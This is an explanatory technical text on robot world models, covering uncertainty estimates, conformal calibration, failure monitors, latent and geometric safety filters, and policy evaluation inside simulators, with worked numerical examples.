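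The check is even weaker when the same error affects both the choice of action and the forecast used to check it. Suppose that 1% of proposed actions are unsafe and that an independent checker would miss one in ten of those. Then 0.1% of proposed actions would be unsafe and pass the check. Now suppose that 90% of the unsafe actions come from an error in the modeled scene, such as a missing hand, that also affects the forecast. The forecast misses all of these and a tenth of the rest, so 0.91% of proposed actions are unsafe and pass the check.

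A robot can fail even when its model predicts the outcome accurately. *GreenWAM* (2026) compared a model's predicted images with what the camera later recorded in the RoboTwin simulator. In successful runs under familiar conditions, the squared pixel error was typically about one-ninth of the error from repeating the last image. In one failed run, the model correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order, but still produced the actions that put them there. In another failed run, with randomised surroundings, the predicted scene drifted away from the real one.

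Comparing the forecast with later observations is a better test than comparing it with the model's own action, because the observations provide new information. A method called FFDC does this, and shortens or replaces the plan when the forecast and observations diverge. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) describes it as an exception among models that generate actions from a predicted future, since the others don't use the prediction again once they have the actions. FFDC could catch a failure like the drifting one in *GreenWAM*, but probably not the wrongly ordered blocks, where the forecast was right. The robot also has to start moving before FFDC has anything to compare.

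### Disagreement among several models

Another response is to train several models, each from different random starting parameters or on a different sample of the data, and measure how much they disagree. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer and are more likely to differ where data are scarce, so the spread of their predictions is an estimate of model uncertainty. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) compares candidate actions partly by how much independently trained predictors disagree.

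To see the limit of this method, write the prediction of model m for a plan a as

fₘ(a) = y(a) + c(a) + εₘ(a),

where y is the true outcome, c is an error that all the models share, and εₘ is the error of that model alone. The spread between models depends only on εₘ, because c is the same for all of them. Five models trained on the same successful grasps may all predict that a wet glass will stay in the gripper. Their disagreement would be close to zero, and the planner would treat the plan as well understood.

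Training the models on different data, or giving them different sensors, should reduce the error they share. Using five models instead of one increases the computation for a PointWorld plan from 5,120 rollouts to 25,600.

A single network can estimate its own uncertainty with less computation, but the estimate may reflect noise in the training data rather than the network's unfamiliarity with an object. PointWorld's unreliability estimate, s, was higher along the edge of a falling cloth, where the motion is harder to predict. But training uses s mainly to discount noisy recordings, so an unfamiliar glass could get a low s just because the recordings of similar-looking objects were clean. Huang and colleagues set s to a constant for simulated data because it had made training unstable there. The PointWorld planner doesn't use s.

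### Penalties on uncertain plans

Once there is an estimate of uncertainty u(a), a planner can add it to the cost:

J′(a) = J(a) + λ u(a).

Wang and colleagues list MOPO among the defences against errors in the dynamics model. This method similarly penalises uncertain predictions, but does so while training a policy. In planning, the penalty keeps the robot's movements closer to those in its training data.

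The planner's choice depends on λ, the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose that a fast swing has a predicted cost of 2 and an uncertainty of 5, while a slow reach has a cost of 4 and an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 1, the totals (cost plus λ times uncertainty) are 7 for the swing and 5 for the reach, so the planner picks the reach. With λ = 0.25, they are 3.25 and 4.25, so it picks the swing. If λ is very large, the planner can end up choosing not to move the robot. Developers have to tune λ on real outcomes, and the right value may change with the task.

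A penalty helps only when the dangerous plans have higher estimated uncertainty than the safe ones. The 1,000 equally good plans are all equally uncertain, so the penalty raises every cost by the same amount and the planner picks the same plan as it would without it. The uncertainty estimate u also contains errors, and the planner will tend to select plans for which u is too low.

If a planner treats uncertainty as a penalty on a plan's score, the robot can still choose an uncertain plan because it finishes the task much faster, even when the uncertainty is about the position of a person's hand. Some safety filters prevent this by rejecting any action whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit.

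### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts measured errors into a bound on the next error. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds for finite samples and any distribution of errors if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

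Suppose that developers run the arm 99 times with a glass and record how far the glass ends up from its predicted position each time. They want a bound that the next error exceeds at most 5% of the time. The method works in three steps:

1. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
2. Calculate the rank (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95.
3. Use the 95th smallest error as the bound.

If the next case is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 95%. If that calibration error is 3 cm, the planner can keep an extra 3 cm between the glass and the person's hand.

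This needs no assumption about how the model works, which is useful for a network with a billion parameters, but a miss rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs. For example, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 runs.

### Why the guarantee weakens in planning

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hide bad performance on the dangerous ones. Suppose that 90% of cases are movements through free space, where the error exceeds the bound 0.5% of the time, and 10% are grasps, where it does so 45.5% of the time. The overall miss rate is

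0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 45.5% = 5%,

exactly as promised, but the bound fails in almost half the grasps. Developers can calibrate grasps separately if they collect enough of them. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true coverage of a particular bound varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

Exchangeability is hard to achieve on a robot. A new glass, a wet table or a worn gripper can produce larger errors than the calibration runs did, so a declared operating envelope has to state the conditions those runs covered. Successive moments of one run are also related to each other. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) studies calibration for a fixed world model when the policy changes. Its real-robot data comprise 192 one-step transitions from only 15 episodes of a Franka arm picking, pushing and folding. If each episode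 counted as one case, 15 would be too few for a 5% miss rate, which needs at least 19. The study also measures error in compressed image features, so a bound on that error would not directly give a clearance in centimetres.

The planner itself causes the most serious problem, because it changes which actions the robot takes. Return to the 1,000 equally good plans with independent normal errors. For a plan picked at random, the model overestimates the merit by more than 1.64σ only 5% of the time, so 1.64σ is a valid 95% bound. The chosen plan has the largest error of the 1,000, and the chance that this stays below 1.64σ is

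0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³.

The bound holds for 95% of the plans but almost never for the one the robot executes. In practice, errors are correlated and some plans are better than others, so coverage will usually fall by less, but the conformal guarantee doesn't limit how far it can fall.

One remedy is to require a bound that covers all 1,000 plans at once. Dividing the 5% miss rate equally among the plans allows 0.005% for each, which requires at least 19,999 calibration cases and produces a much wider bound. A more practical remedy is to calibrate on plans the planner has selected, so that the recorded errors include the effect of selection. The bound then applies only to that planner with that cost function. If developers add the bound to the cost function to keep the arm further from people, the planner will select different plans, and the developers will have to measure the errors again.

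### Failure detection on real robots

Recent robot experiments mostly use these methods to detect failures during a task, which is easier than guaranteeing a plan in advance. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) trains a probabilistic world model only on normal, completed runs of a two-armed robot and uses the model's uncertainty as an alarm. The alarm distinguished normal runs from failures on the real robot and ran more than 9 checks per second. The paper acknowledges that its data violate exchangeability, so the alarm threshold has only empirical support. It also says that detection of failures that develop slowly over a task needs improvement.

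*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also sets its alarm threshold from normal episodes. It finds each calibration episode's largest deviation from the average normal run and bases the threshold on those maxima. Using the maximum matters because a monitor makes many checks, such as 180 in a 20-second task at 9 checks per second. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, almost every normal run would trigger one. The method omits the small correction for sample size that turned 99 cases into a rank out of 100, so *Robot-WATCHDOG* treats the error level as approximate. With 20 calibration episodes, this omission could mean using the 19th smallest value instead of the 20th, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 95% to about 90%.

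Calibrating on normal episodes controls only the false-alarm rate. It doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will detect, because that depends on how different from normal operation a failure looks to the model. A glass that slips slowly inside the gripper may look almost normal until it falls.

A failure monitor's usefulness depends on its detection rate, its false alarm rate and how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot carries 1,000 glasses and drops 10. A monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of normal runs would catch 8 of the drops, miss 2 and raise about 50 false alarms. Only about 14% of its alarms would be real, so operators might start to ignore them. An alarm may also come too late to save the glass, although it could still stop the arm from pushing shards towards a person.

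The paper on the two-armed monitor proposes, as future work, correcting failures by searching for the actions that minimise the model's uncertainty. This would turn the monitor's score into a planning objective. The search would favour actions whose uncertainty the model underestimates, so the monitor's alarm would be least reliable for the actions the search selected.

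## How a safety filter blocks dangerous actions

Unlike an alarm, which only warns that a robot is in trouble, a safety filter controls what the robot does next. It checks every action that a policy, a planner or a human operator proposes, allows the action if the robot could still avoid failure afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a fallback action. Timing is difficult because failure can become unavoidable well before anything has visibly gone wrong.

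### When failure becomes unavoidable

Suppose the arm has tipped a full glass so quickly that water will spill whatever the arm does next. A program that only detects spilled water would not flag this state, because no water has left the glass yet. Reachability analysis still classifies it as unsafe, because every available action leads to failure.

Let m(z) be the safety margin of state z, which is negative if a failure has already happened, and let f be the world model. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard form of the method, defines the value of a state by the recursion

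V(z) = min( m(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) ).

The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. V(z) is therefore the lowest margin that the robot will have from z onwards if it always acts as safely as possible, which is how *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also defines it. If the tilted glass has a margin of 0.5, but every action leads to a spill with a margin of −1, then

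V = min(0.5, −1) = −1.

If one action could bring the glass upright and reach a state with a value of 0.4, V would be 0.4 and the state would be safe.

A state with V ≥ 0 has a non-negative margin and at least one action that leads to another state with V ≥ 0. The same is true of that next state, and so on. A robot that starts in a state with V ≥ 0 and always takes the safest action therefore never fails. The argument is valid only if f and m are correct and V solves the recursion exactly.

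A computer can solve the recursion on a grid when the state has three or four numbers, but not when it has hundreds. Developers then approximate V with reinforcement learning, using the discounted form

V(z) = (1 − γ) m(z) + γ min( m(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) ),

where γ is slightly below 1. The discount ensures that the recursion has a single solution that repeated updates approach, but it also changes the answer. Suppose a spill is unavoidable in k steps and the margin stays at 0.5 until then. The discounted value is

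V = 0.5 − 1.5γᵏ.

With γ = 0.9, V is positive when the spill is 11 or more steps away, so the state looks safe even though the robot can no longer prevent the spill. At 15 decisions a second, V turns negative only about 0.7 seconds before the spill. With γ = 0.99, V turns negative about 7 seconds before it.

### Latent Safety Filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied the recursion to the latent states of a world model. They call the result a Latent Safety Filter and build it in four steps:

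1. They train a world model on recordings of the robot, including failures.
2. People label the images in which a failure is visible, and a classifier m(z) learns to return positive numbers for safe states and negative ones for failures. Its loss is max(0, δ − m(z)) for a safe state and max(0, δ + m(z)) for a failed one, where δ is a small positive number that discourages outputs close to zero.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces V and a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest value.
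4. During operation, the world model predicts the next state under the proposed action. If its value is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Nobody has to write an equation for a spill or demonstrate how to prevent one. On the real robot, the threshold is 0.3 rather than zero, to allow for delays and errors. In the example with γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.3 would extend the warning from 10 steps to 19.

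The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, because they could compute the exact answer for comparison. Working from images, the filter classified 97.6% of states correctly and mislabeled 0.3% as safe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which avoidance was possible.

A simulated arm then had to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over, though it could touch and tilt them. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%. A competing method, which estimates the risk of failure, reduced failures to 22% at its stricter setting but left 70% of runs unfinished. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28.

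In a hardware test, a Franka arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. To produce a policy that often spilled, the researchers trained it on demonstrations in which people lifted a sealed bag by the wrong end. In 15 runs with a successful grasp, this policy spilled sweets 11 times without the filter and 4 times with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy dropped one sweet in one run with the filter and one sweet in one run without it, so the filter did not hinder that policy.

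This is an improvement, but 4 spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 55%. The filter also depended on familiar physics. It still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. In one of those cases, it began to intervene before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the familiar ones, while the dynamics model had not been trained on how the new bags move. A filter trained on tumblers could fail in the same way with a wine glass.

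### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A world model can predict a harmless outcome only because it has no data on the harmful one. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a simulated car driving into a region that the training data never covered. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe position, so a filter that relies on this prediction allows the action.

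Their filter, UNISafe, measures model uncertainty u by the disagreement among an ensemble of predictors, and counts a state as a failure if u exceeds a limit ε. The new margin is

m̃ = min( m(z), κ(ε − u) ),

where κ is a positive constant. Because this margin enters the recursion, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help reaching unfamiliar ones. Conformal prediction sets ε from held-out recordings of familiar situations, so it limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

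The researchers tested it on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only, with unfamiliar states as failures | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
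| UNISafe, with randomness also counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter trained only on successes could be useful for fragile objects, for which failure data is hard to collect. It did about as well as the ordinary latent filter, which had examples of failure. UNISafe, which used both kinds of information, did clearly better. The filter in the last row had the fewest failures, but largely because it stopped the robot from finishing, so a failure rate means little without the rate of unfinished tasks.

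Seo and colleagues trained their filter, UNISafe, for a real robot arm playing Jenga, using 720 recordings, of which 90 were failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter.

UNISafe can't help when the ensemble agrees on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low and the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next observation. It then uses the lowest value within a distance q of the new prediction ẑ, where q grows with recent errors:

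V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

In 480 hardware trials, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When camera images arrived ten steps late, the proposed filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. It takes about 40 milliseconds per decision instead of about 18, and has no formal safety guarantee. It also reacts only after a prediction error has appeared, which is too late if, for example, a wet glass slips without warning.

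### Setting a new constraint with an image

A Latent Safety Filter enforces only the constraint its classifier learned. If someone puts a laptop on the table and wants the arm to keep drinks away from it, the developer has to train a new filter. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), instead takes an image of the outcome to avoid as input.

The system encodes the constraint image as a latent state c and measures how similar the current state z is to it. The margin falls as the similarity rises. Raw latent similarity works badly, so a small network first learns from labelled examples which features matter. Training uses random recorded images as constraints, so the filter learns a value V(z; c) for many of them at once. Conformal prediction sets how similar a state must be to c to count as a failure.

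In tests on the simulated car with 50 different constraint images, one AnySafe filter kept the car safe in 92.4% of the starting states from which failure was avoidable. A filter trained for one fixed constraint had a rate of 90.8% on that constraint. Without the network that selects relevant features, AnySafe's rate fell to 83.6%.

In a hardware test, an arm swept chocolates across a table while the AnySafe filter was used to keep them out of a region shown in an image. Over 30 replayed sequences, the chocolates came too close to the region in under 2% of recorded states. AnySafe also detected a new region that three ordinary filters missed. Each of those filters had been trained for one region, and the new region lay between two of those regions.

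Agrawal and colleagues assume that the constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data. Their method also needs detailed labels, but the labels in the sweeping task described only where the objects were. Given a picture of a tipped glass, that filter would therefore probably avoid the glass's location rather than its tilt.

### Filters that work on 3D geometry

For collisions, developers can avoid learned values altogether and compute a filter from the positions of surfaces. Most such filters use a control barrier function B, which is positive in a safe region that the robot is always able to stay inside. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the condition for a system that moves in steps:

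B(f(s, a)) ≥ αB(s), with α between 0 and 1.

The filter chooses the action that meets this condition and is closest to the proposed one. Suppose B is the distance from the arm to a person's hand and α is 0.8. If the arm starts 10 cm away, it must still be at least 8 cm away after one step, 6.4 cm after two, and so on. The arm can approach more and more slowly but never touch the hand.

In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026) apply this to a whole arm with seven joints. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor barrier function because its direction of change jumps wherever two obstacles are equally close, such as halfway between the glass and a hand. To get a smooth one, they take a 3D map of occupied space and solve Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in between.

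The filter can't check every point on the arm's surface, so it checks a sample chosen so that every point lies within a distance ε of a sampled one. It also enlarges every obstacle by ε. If ε is 2 cm and each sampled point stays outside the enlarged obstacles, no part of the arm can touch a real obstacle. The researchers proved this for the entire surface and tested the filter on a real arm among moving obstacles. When ε was very large, the enlarged obstacles sometimes left no movement that the filter could permit.

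Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, build the same kind of function from a point cloud on legged robots and use it in both a planner that looks ahead and a faster filter applied to each command. For mobile robots, *Point Cloud-Based Control Barrier Functions for Model Predictive Control in Safety-Critical Navigation* (2025) places barriers at the points that the robot's predicted path would hit. A map of 3D Gaussians could feed a similar filter, but the developer would have to decide how dense a Gaussian must be to count as solid, since a low cut-off blocks free space and a high one can leave out thin parts of an object, such as a rim.

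These guarantees are stronger than a latent filter's because they use the known geometry and motion of the arm instead of a learned prediction. They still depend on the map, so if the depth cameras miss a glass on the table, the proof doesn't account for it. The guarantees in Wilkinson et al. and Yamaguchi et al. also require the robot's motors to follow the commanded velocities accurately.

### Why avoiding collisions isn't enough

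To pick up a glass of water, the gripper has to touch it, so the developer must exempt that contact from the collision filter. The filter then doesn't limit how the gripper handles the glass. The arm can carry the glass along a path with plenty of clearance and still spill the water. The gripper can also crush the glass or let it slip, because geometry doesn't determine grip force.

Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, note that research has mostly treated slipping separately from safety filters. Their method uses a physics simulator. It runs the planned actions once with the most likely mass and friction, and finds the moment when the grip is closest to slipping. It then recomputes only that moment for other combinations, 2,304 of them in their test. For each contact, the score is

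sideways force / (μ × pressing force),

where a score of 1 means that the object slips. In the earlier example, each finger supports 1.7 newtons of the glass's weight. If each presses with 5 newtons and μ is 0.4, the score is 0.85. If the glass is wet and μ is 0.2, holding it would need a score of 1.7, so it slips.

The method approves a plan if the average score, weighted by probability, is below a chosen tolerance. Averaging can hide a serious risk. If the score is 0.3 with 90% probability and 1 with 10% probability, the average is only 0.37, although the glass has a one in ten chance of falling. When the average is too high, the robot can first make a careful test movement to learn more about the object. Johansson and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with two arms passing a box, and did not design a fallback policy.

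Latent filters can cover hazards that people can label but not easily model, such as spills, so a robot that serves drinks would probably need both kinds of filter.

### What a latent filter guarantees

A state with V ≥ 0 would be safe if a Latent Safety Filter solved its recursion exactly, its encoder kept all the information that matters for safety, its world model predicted correctly, and its classifier recognised every failure. The guarantee therefore applies to the world as the model represents it. In practice, the filter only approximates the solution to the recursion. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance, because errors in the model, the classifier and the value function can combine. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, likewise describes latent filters as important practical safeguards without strict guarantees.

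Even with a perfect dynamics model, a safety filter can miss a danger if the encoder discards safety-relevant information. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026), a theoretical paper, proves this with a small example. The true state has two numbers, x and y, and the encoder keeps only x. x stays at 0, y grows in proportion to itself, and the true safety margin is 1 − x − y. If y starts at 0, the margin stays at 1. If y starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01eᵗ and the margin turns negative after about 4.6 seconds. The latent state is identical in both cases and the latent model predicts it perfectly, so no monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish them.

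They also show when a guarantee does carry over. If the hidden quantity shrinks, the true margin can fall below zero only by a limited amount, which comes partly from prediction error and partly from how much safety varies among real states that share a latent state. A developer can add both parts to the filter's margin. The temperature of tea in a cup is manageable because the tea cools and the developer can assume the hottest likely starting temperature. The temperature of a pan on a hotplate is much harder to manage because it rises.

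### Hazards the sensors cannot show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a safety filter on a robot that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a thermal camera, but failed to do so in 17 of 20 with an ordinary camera.

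One remedy was to use the thermal camera only during training, to teach the world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with a thermal camera.

In the other task, an opaque bottle was either empty or full of rice, and the robot had to avoid spilling. A camera can show a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the actions that caused a spill. A model with a touch sensor did so for only one.

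The researchers then used conformal prediction to choose stricter thresholds, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. With these thresholds, both filters allowed spills in 14% of trials with a full bottle. But because calibration can make up for missing information only by refusing more actions, the camera-only filter also blocked most harmless movements. It let the robot tip an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

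An encoder can also discard a hazard that the camera does show. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian steered a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block that was visible in every image. They compared three filters, each calibrated to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| What the filter uses | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
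|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| A latent state trained for both prediction and safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The filter that used the planner's latent state met its overall target but accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never both accepted the safe action and refused the dangerous one. The filter that used the separate encoder did both in 86% of pairs, and it let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter.

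This is a good argument for giving the filter its own encoder, although the evidence comes from one simulated maze. A separate encoder also can't recover anything missing from the images. The calibration used random actions, and the researchers leave it to future work to extend the bound to actions chosen by a planner.

### Fallback actions that cause harm

Blocking an action protects people only if the fallback is safer than the action it replaces. In the wax experiment, the camera-only filter could intervene and still leave the pan on the hotplate, because its model had not learned that lifting the pan helps. In the block-pulling task, the ordinary latent filter sometimes proposed unfamiliar fallback actions whose safety it overestimated.

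Stopping can also be unsafe. The proof for the maze filters assumes that the fallback keeps the system in a state from which it can recover. In the maze, the fallback was to brake, and the researchers checked 2,500 rollouts to confirm that the ball came to rest without a later collision. But if a filter brakes an arm carrying a nearly full glass of water, the water could spill. An arm that stops from 0.25 metres per second in 0.05 seconds decelerates at 5 m/s². If that deceleration were sustained, the water surface would tilt by about 27° and rise about 1.8 cm up the front of a glass 7 cm wide.

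Sudden switching can also prevent the robot from doing its job. In the LatentCBF study, the source of the step-by-step barrier condition above, an ordinary latent filter kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also from lifting the bag. Nakamura and colleagues turned the learned value into a barrier function so that the filter adjusts actions gradually. This required a smoother failure classifier, because one whose output jumps between "safe" and "failed" doesn't show that failure is approaching. They also had to train on the task policy's actions as well as the fallback's. On hardware, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

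Adding a second filter can create a new conflict. Suppose that the arm can prevent a spill only by moving left, under the tilting glass, and can avoid a person's hand only by moving right. A spill filter and a collision filter would each find a safe action, but no action satisfies both. If the collision filter has the last word, the water spills, and if the spill filter does, the arm hits the hand. The developer can instead compute one value from the combined margin

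m(z) = min( m_spill(z), m_collision(z) ).

The recursion then counts this state as unsafe, so the filter can intervene earlier, while a single action can still avoid both. This requires one model that predicts the water and the person's hand together. None of the latent filters described here was tested with a person reaching into the workspace.

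## How robot policies are tested inside a world model

A safety filter judges one action at a time, but developers also need to know how often a whole policy fails. Finding out on a real robot takes many trials, and a failure can break something or hurt someone. Developers can instead run the policy inside a world model. For the robot that fetches a glass of water, the test would go as follows:

1. The robot's cameras photograph a real starting scene, and the world model takes the images as its starting state.
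2. The policy receives the images and an instruction, and returns a short batch of movements.
3. The world model predicts what the cameras would show as the robot makes those movements.
4. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses its next movements. This repeats until the task ends or time runs out.
5. A judge decides whether the robot succeeded.
6. The developers repeat the test from many starting scenes and compare the success rate with that of real runs.

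The policy responds to its observations, as it would on a real robot. But the world model gets no real observations after the first images, so its errors build up, as in any rollout.

Many policies need more than images from fixed cameras. 3D World Simulator can also supply touch readings and views from moving wrist cameras. In *RoboWorld*, the test program calculates the arm's joint angles by adding up the policy's velocity commands, which assumes that the arm always moves as commanded. A real arm that pushed against someone's hand would slow down, and its joint sensors would register the change. In the test, the policy would receive joint angles calculated as if nothing had blocked the arm.

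A rule, a person or a vision-language model can judge whether the robot succeeded. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* uses rules. In the assembly task, for example, the plug has to end up in the socket. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) had people score the predicted videos in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, which describes the first version of a system now called WorldGym. They found that GPT-4o recognised 95% of successes in simulated recordings and 81% in recordings of a real robot, and rarely mistook a failure for a success.

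Automatic judges can miss brief events. In *RoboWorld*, the judge, GPT-4o, receives one frame per second, so it could miss the robot arm brushing against a person's hand between two frames. Its prompt also covers only progress on the task, so it might not report the contact even if a frame showed it.

### Five comparisons with a reference

Studies usually report the Pearson correlation r between simulated and reference scores. It measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line, and r = 1 means they fit a rising line exactly. HF-WM, the video world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, has one of the highest correlations.

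| System | Policies | Tests | Judge | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D World Simulator | Four types, at several stages of training | 20 starting scenes for each of three tasks | Rules | Real robot | Described as strong |
| WorldGym, first version | One policy and three noisier versions of it | 32 runs for each of four task groups with the original policy | GPT-4o | LIBERO simulator | Order mostly right, rates wrong |
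| Veo simulator | Eight versions of one policy model | 80 combinations of scene and instruction | People | Real robot | Order right, rates too low |
| RoboWorld | Eight | 4,186 rollouts in total | GPT-4o | Real-robot leaderboard | r = 0.989 |
| HF-WM | Six | 90 runs per policy | GPT-5 | Real outcomes of the same runs | r = 0.983 |

Only 3D World Simulator keeps an explicit 3D scene. In its published comparison plot, each point represents one policy at one stage of training, tested in 20 real and 20 simulated runs. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 27% to 73%. The simulator could therefore overstate a policy's success rate by 20 points without the error being detectable from that policy's comparison.

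The correlation of 0.989 in *RoboWorld* is between a score from 0 to 5 for progress on the task and each policy's score on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot tests. When *RoboWorld* counts only successes, the correlation falls to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it is 0.944 for the progress score and 0.876 for successes.

The progress score gives 4 points out of 5 to a run in which the world model breaks down after the robot has begun handling the right object. This is reasonable for ranking policies, because a policy shouldn't lose points when the world model makes an object vanish. But it means that runs with unknown outcomes get a high score, and when a robot handles a glass of water, most of the danger comes after the gripper touches the glass.

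*RoboWorld* also tests the policies in places where real trials would be impractical, such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility. An image editor changed the surroundings in real photographs to produce 746 usable starting scenes. The resulting scores still correlated at 0.970 with the leaderboard. However, the leaderboard scores come from the original RoboArena settings, and nobody ran the robots in the edited ones. The correlation therefore shows that new scenery barely changed how the model ranked the policies, but how a robot would behave in a nuclear facility remains untested.

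HF-WM has the smallest reported error in success rates, an average of 2.41 percentage points. In its test, HF-WM receives the first image and the actions from a real run and predicts the remaining images. This is easier than the procedure described above, because the policy doesn't act on predicted images. The actions may reveal the outcome, since a policy that has missed an object often reaches for it again. A developer also needs the real run to get the actions, so this test can't replace hardware trials of a new policy.

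An error of 2.41 points is about 2 runs in 90, but it is a net figure. If the model wrongly showed success in 10 runs and failure in 8, the success rate would be off by only 2 runs, although 18 predictions were wrong.

Choromanski and colleagues checked their simulator, a version of Google's Veo 2 video model further trained on robot data, against more than 1,600 real trials. The robot was an ALOHA 2, and each simulated run lasted 8 seconds. They also tested how well the simulator predicts the effect of unfamiliar conditions. For their best policy, it correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would reduce performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The correlation over these conditions was 0.86. The videos also showed a reason for some failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

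### Correlation is not accuracy

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, and a world model gives them 60%, 70% and 80%. The real rates differ from their mean by −20, 0 and 20 points, and the simulated rates differ from theirs by −10, 0 and 10. The correlation is

r = (200 + 0 + 200) / √(800 × 200) = 1.

The correlation is perfect, but the model overstates the success rates by 40, 30 and 20 points. A developer who requires a 70% success rate would approve two policies whose real success rates are 40% and 60%. The correlation doesn't reveal the error because it stays the same if every simulated rate is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number.

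Quevedo and colleagues measured errors of this size. They ran OpenVLA, a policy that had produced some of the world model's training data, and then added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Original policy, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Original policy, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
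| Original policy, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Moderate noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Strong noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

For the original policy, the correlation over the four task groups works out to about 0.98, although every simulated success rate is 16 to 31 points too low. The simulated rates for the noisy versions are too high. Quevedo and colleagues note that the world model preserves the order of the task groups and the order of the noisy versions. But the original policy scores lower in the world model than the slightly noisy version, which is much worse in LIBERO. Averaged equally over the four task groups, the original policy succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model, while the slightly noisy version succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the world model. The simulated rates have standard errors of up to 16 points,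 so another test could reverse the order of the two policies in the world model, but the model clearly fails to reproduce the drop of almost 60 points seen in LIBERO.

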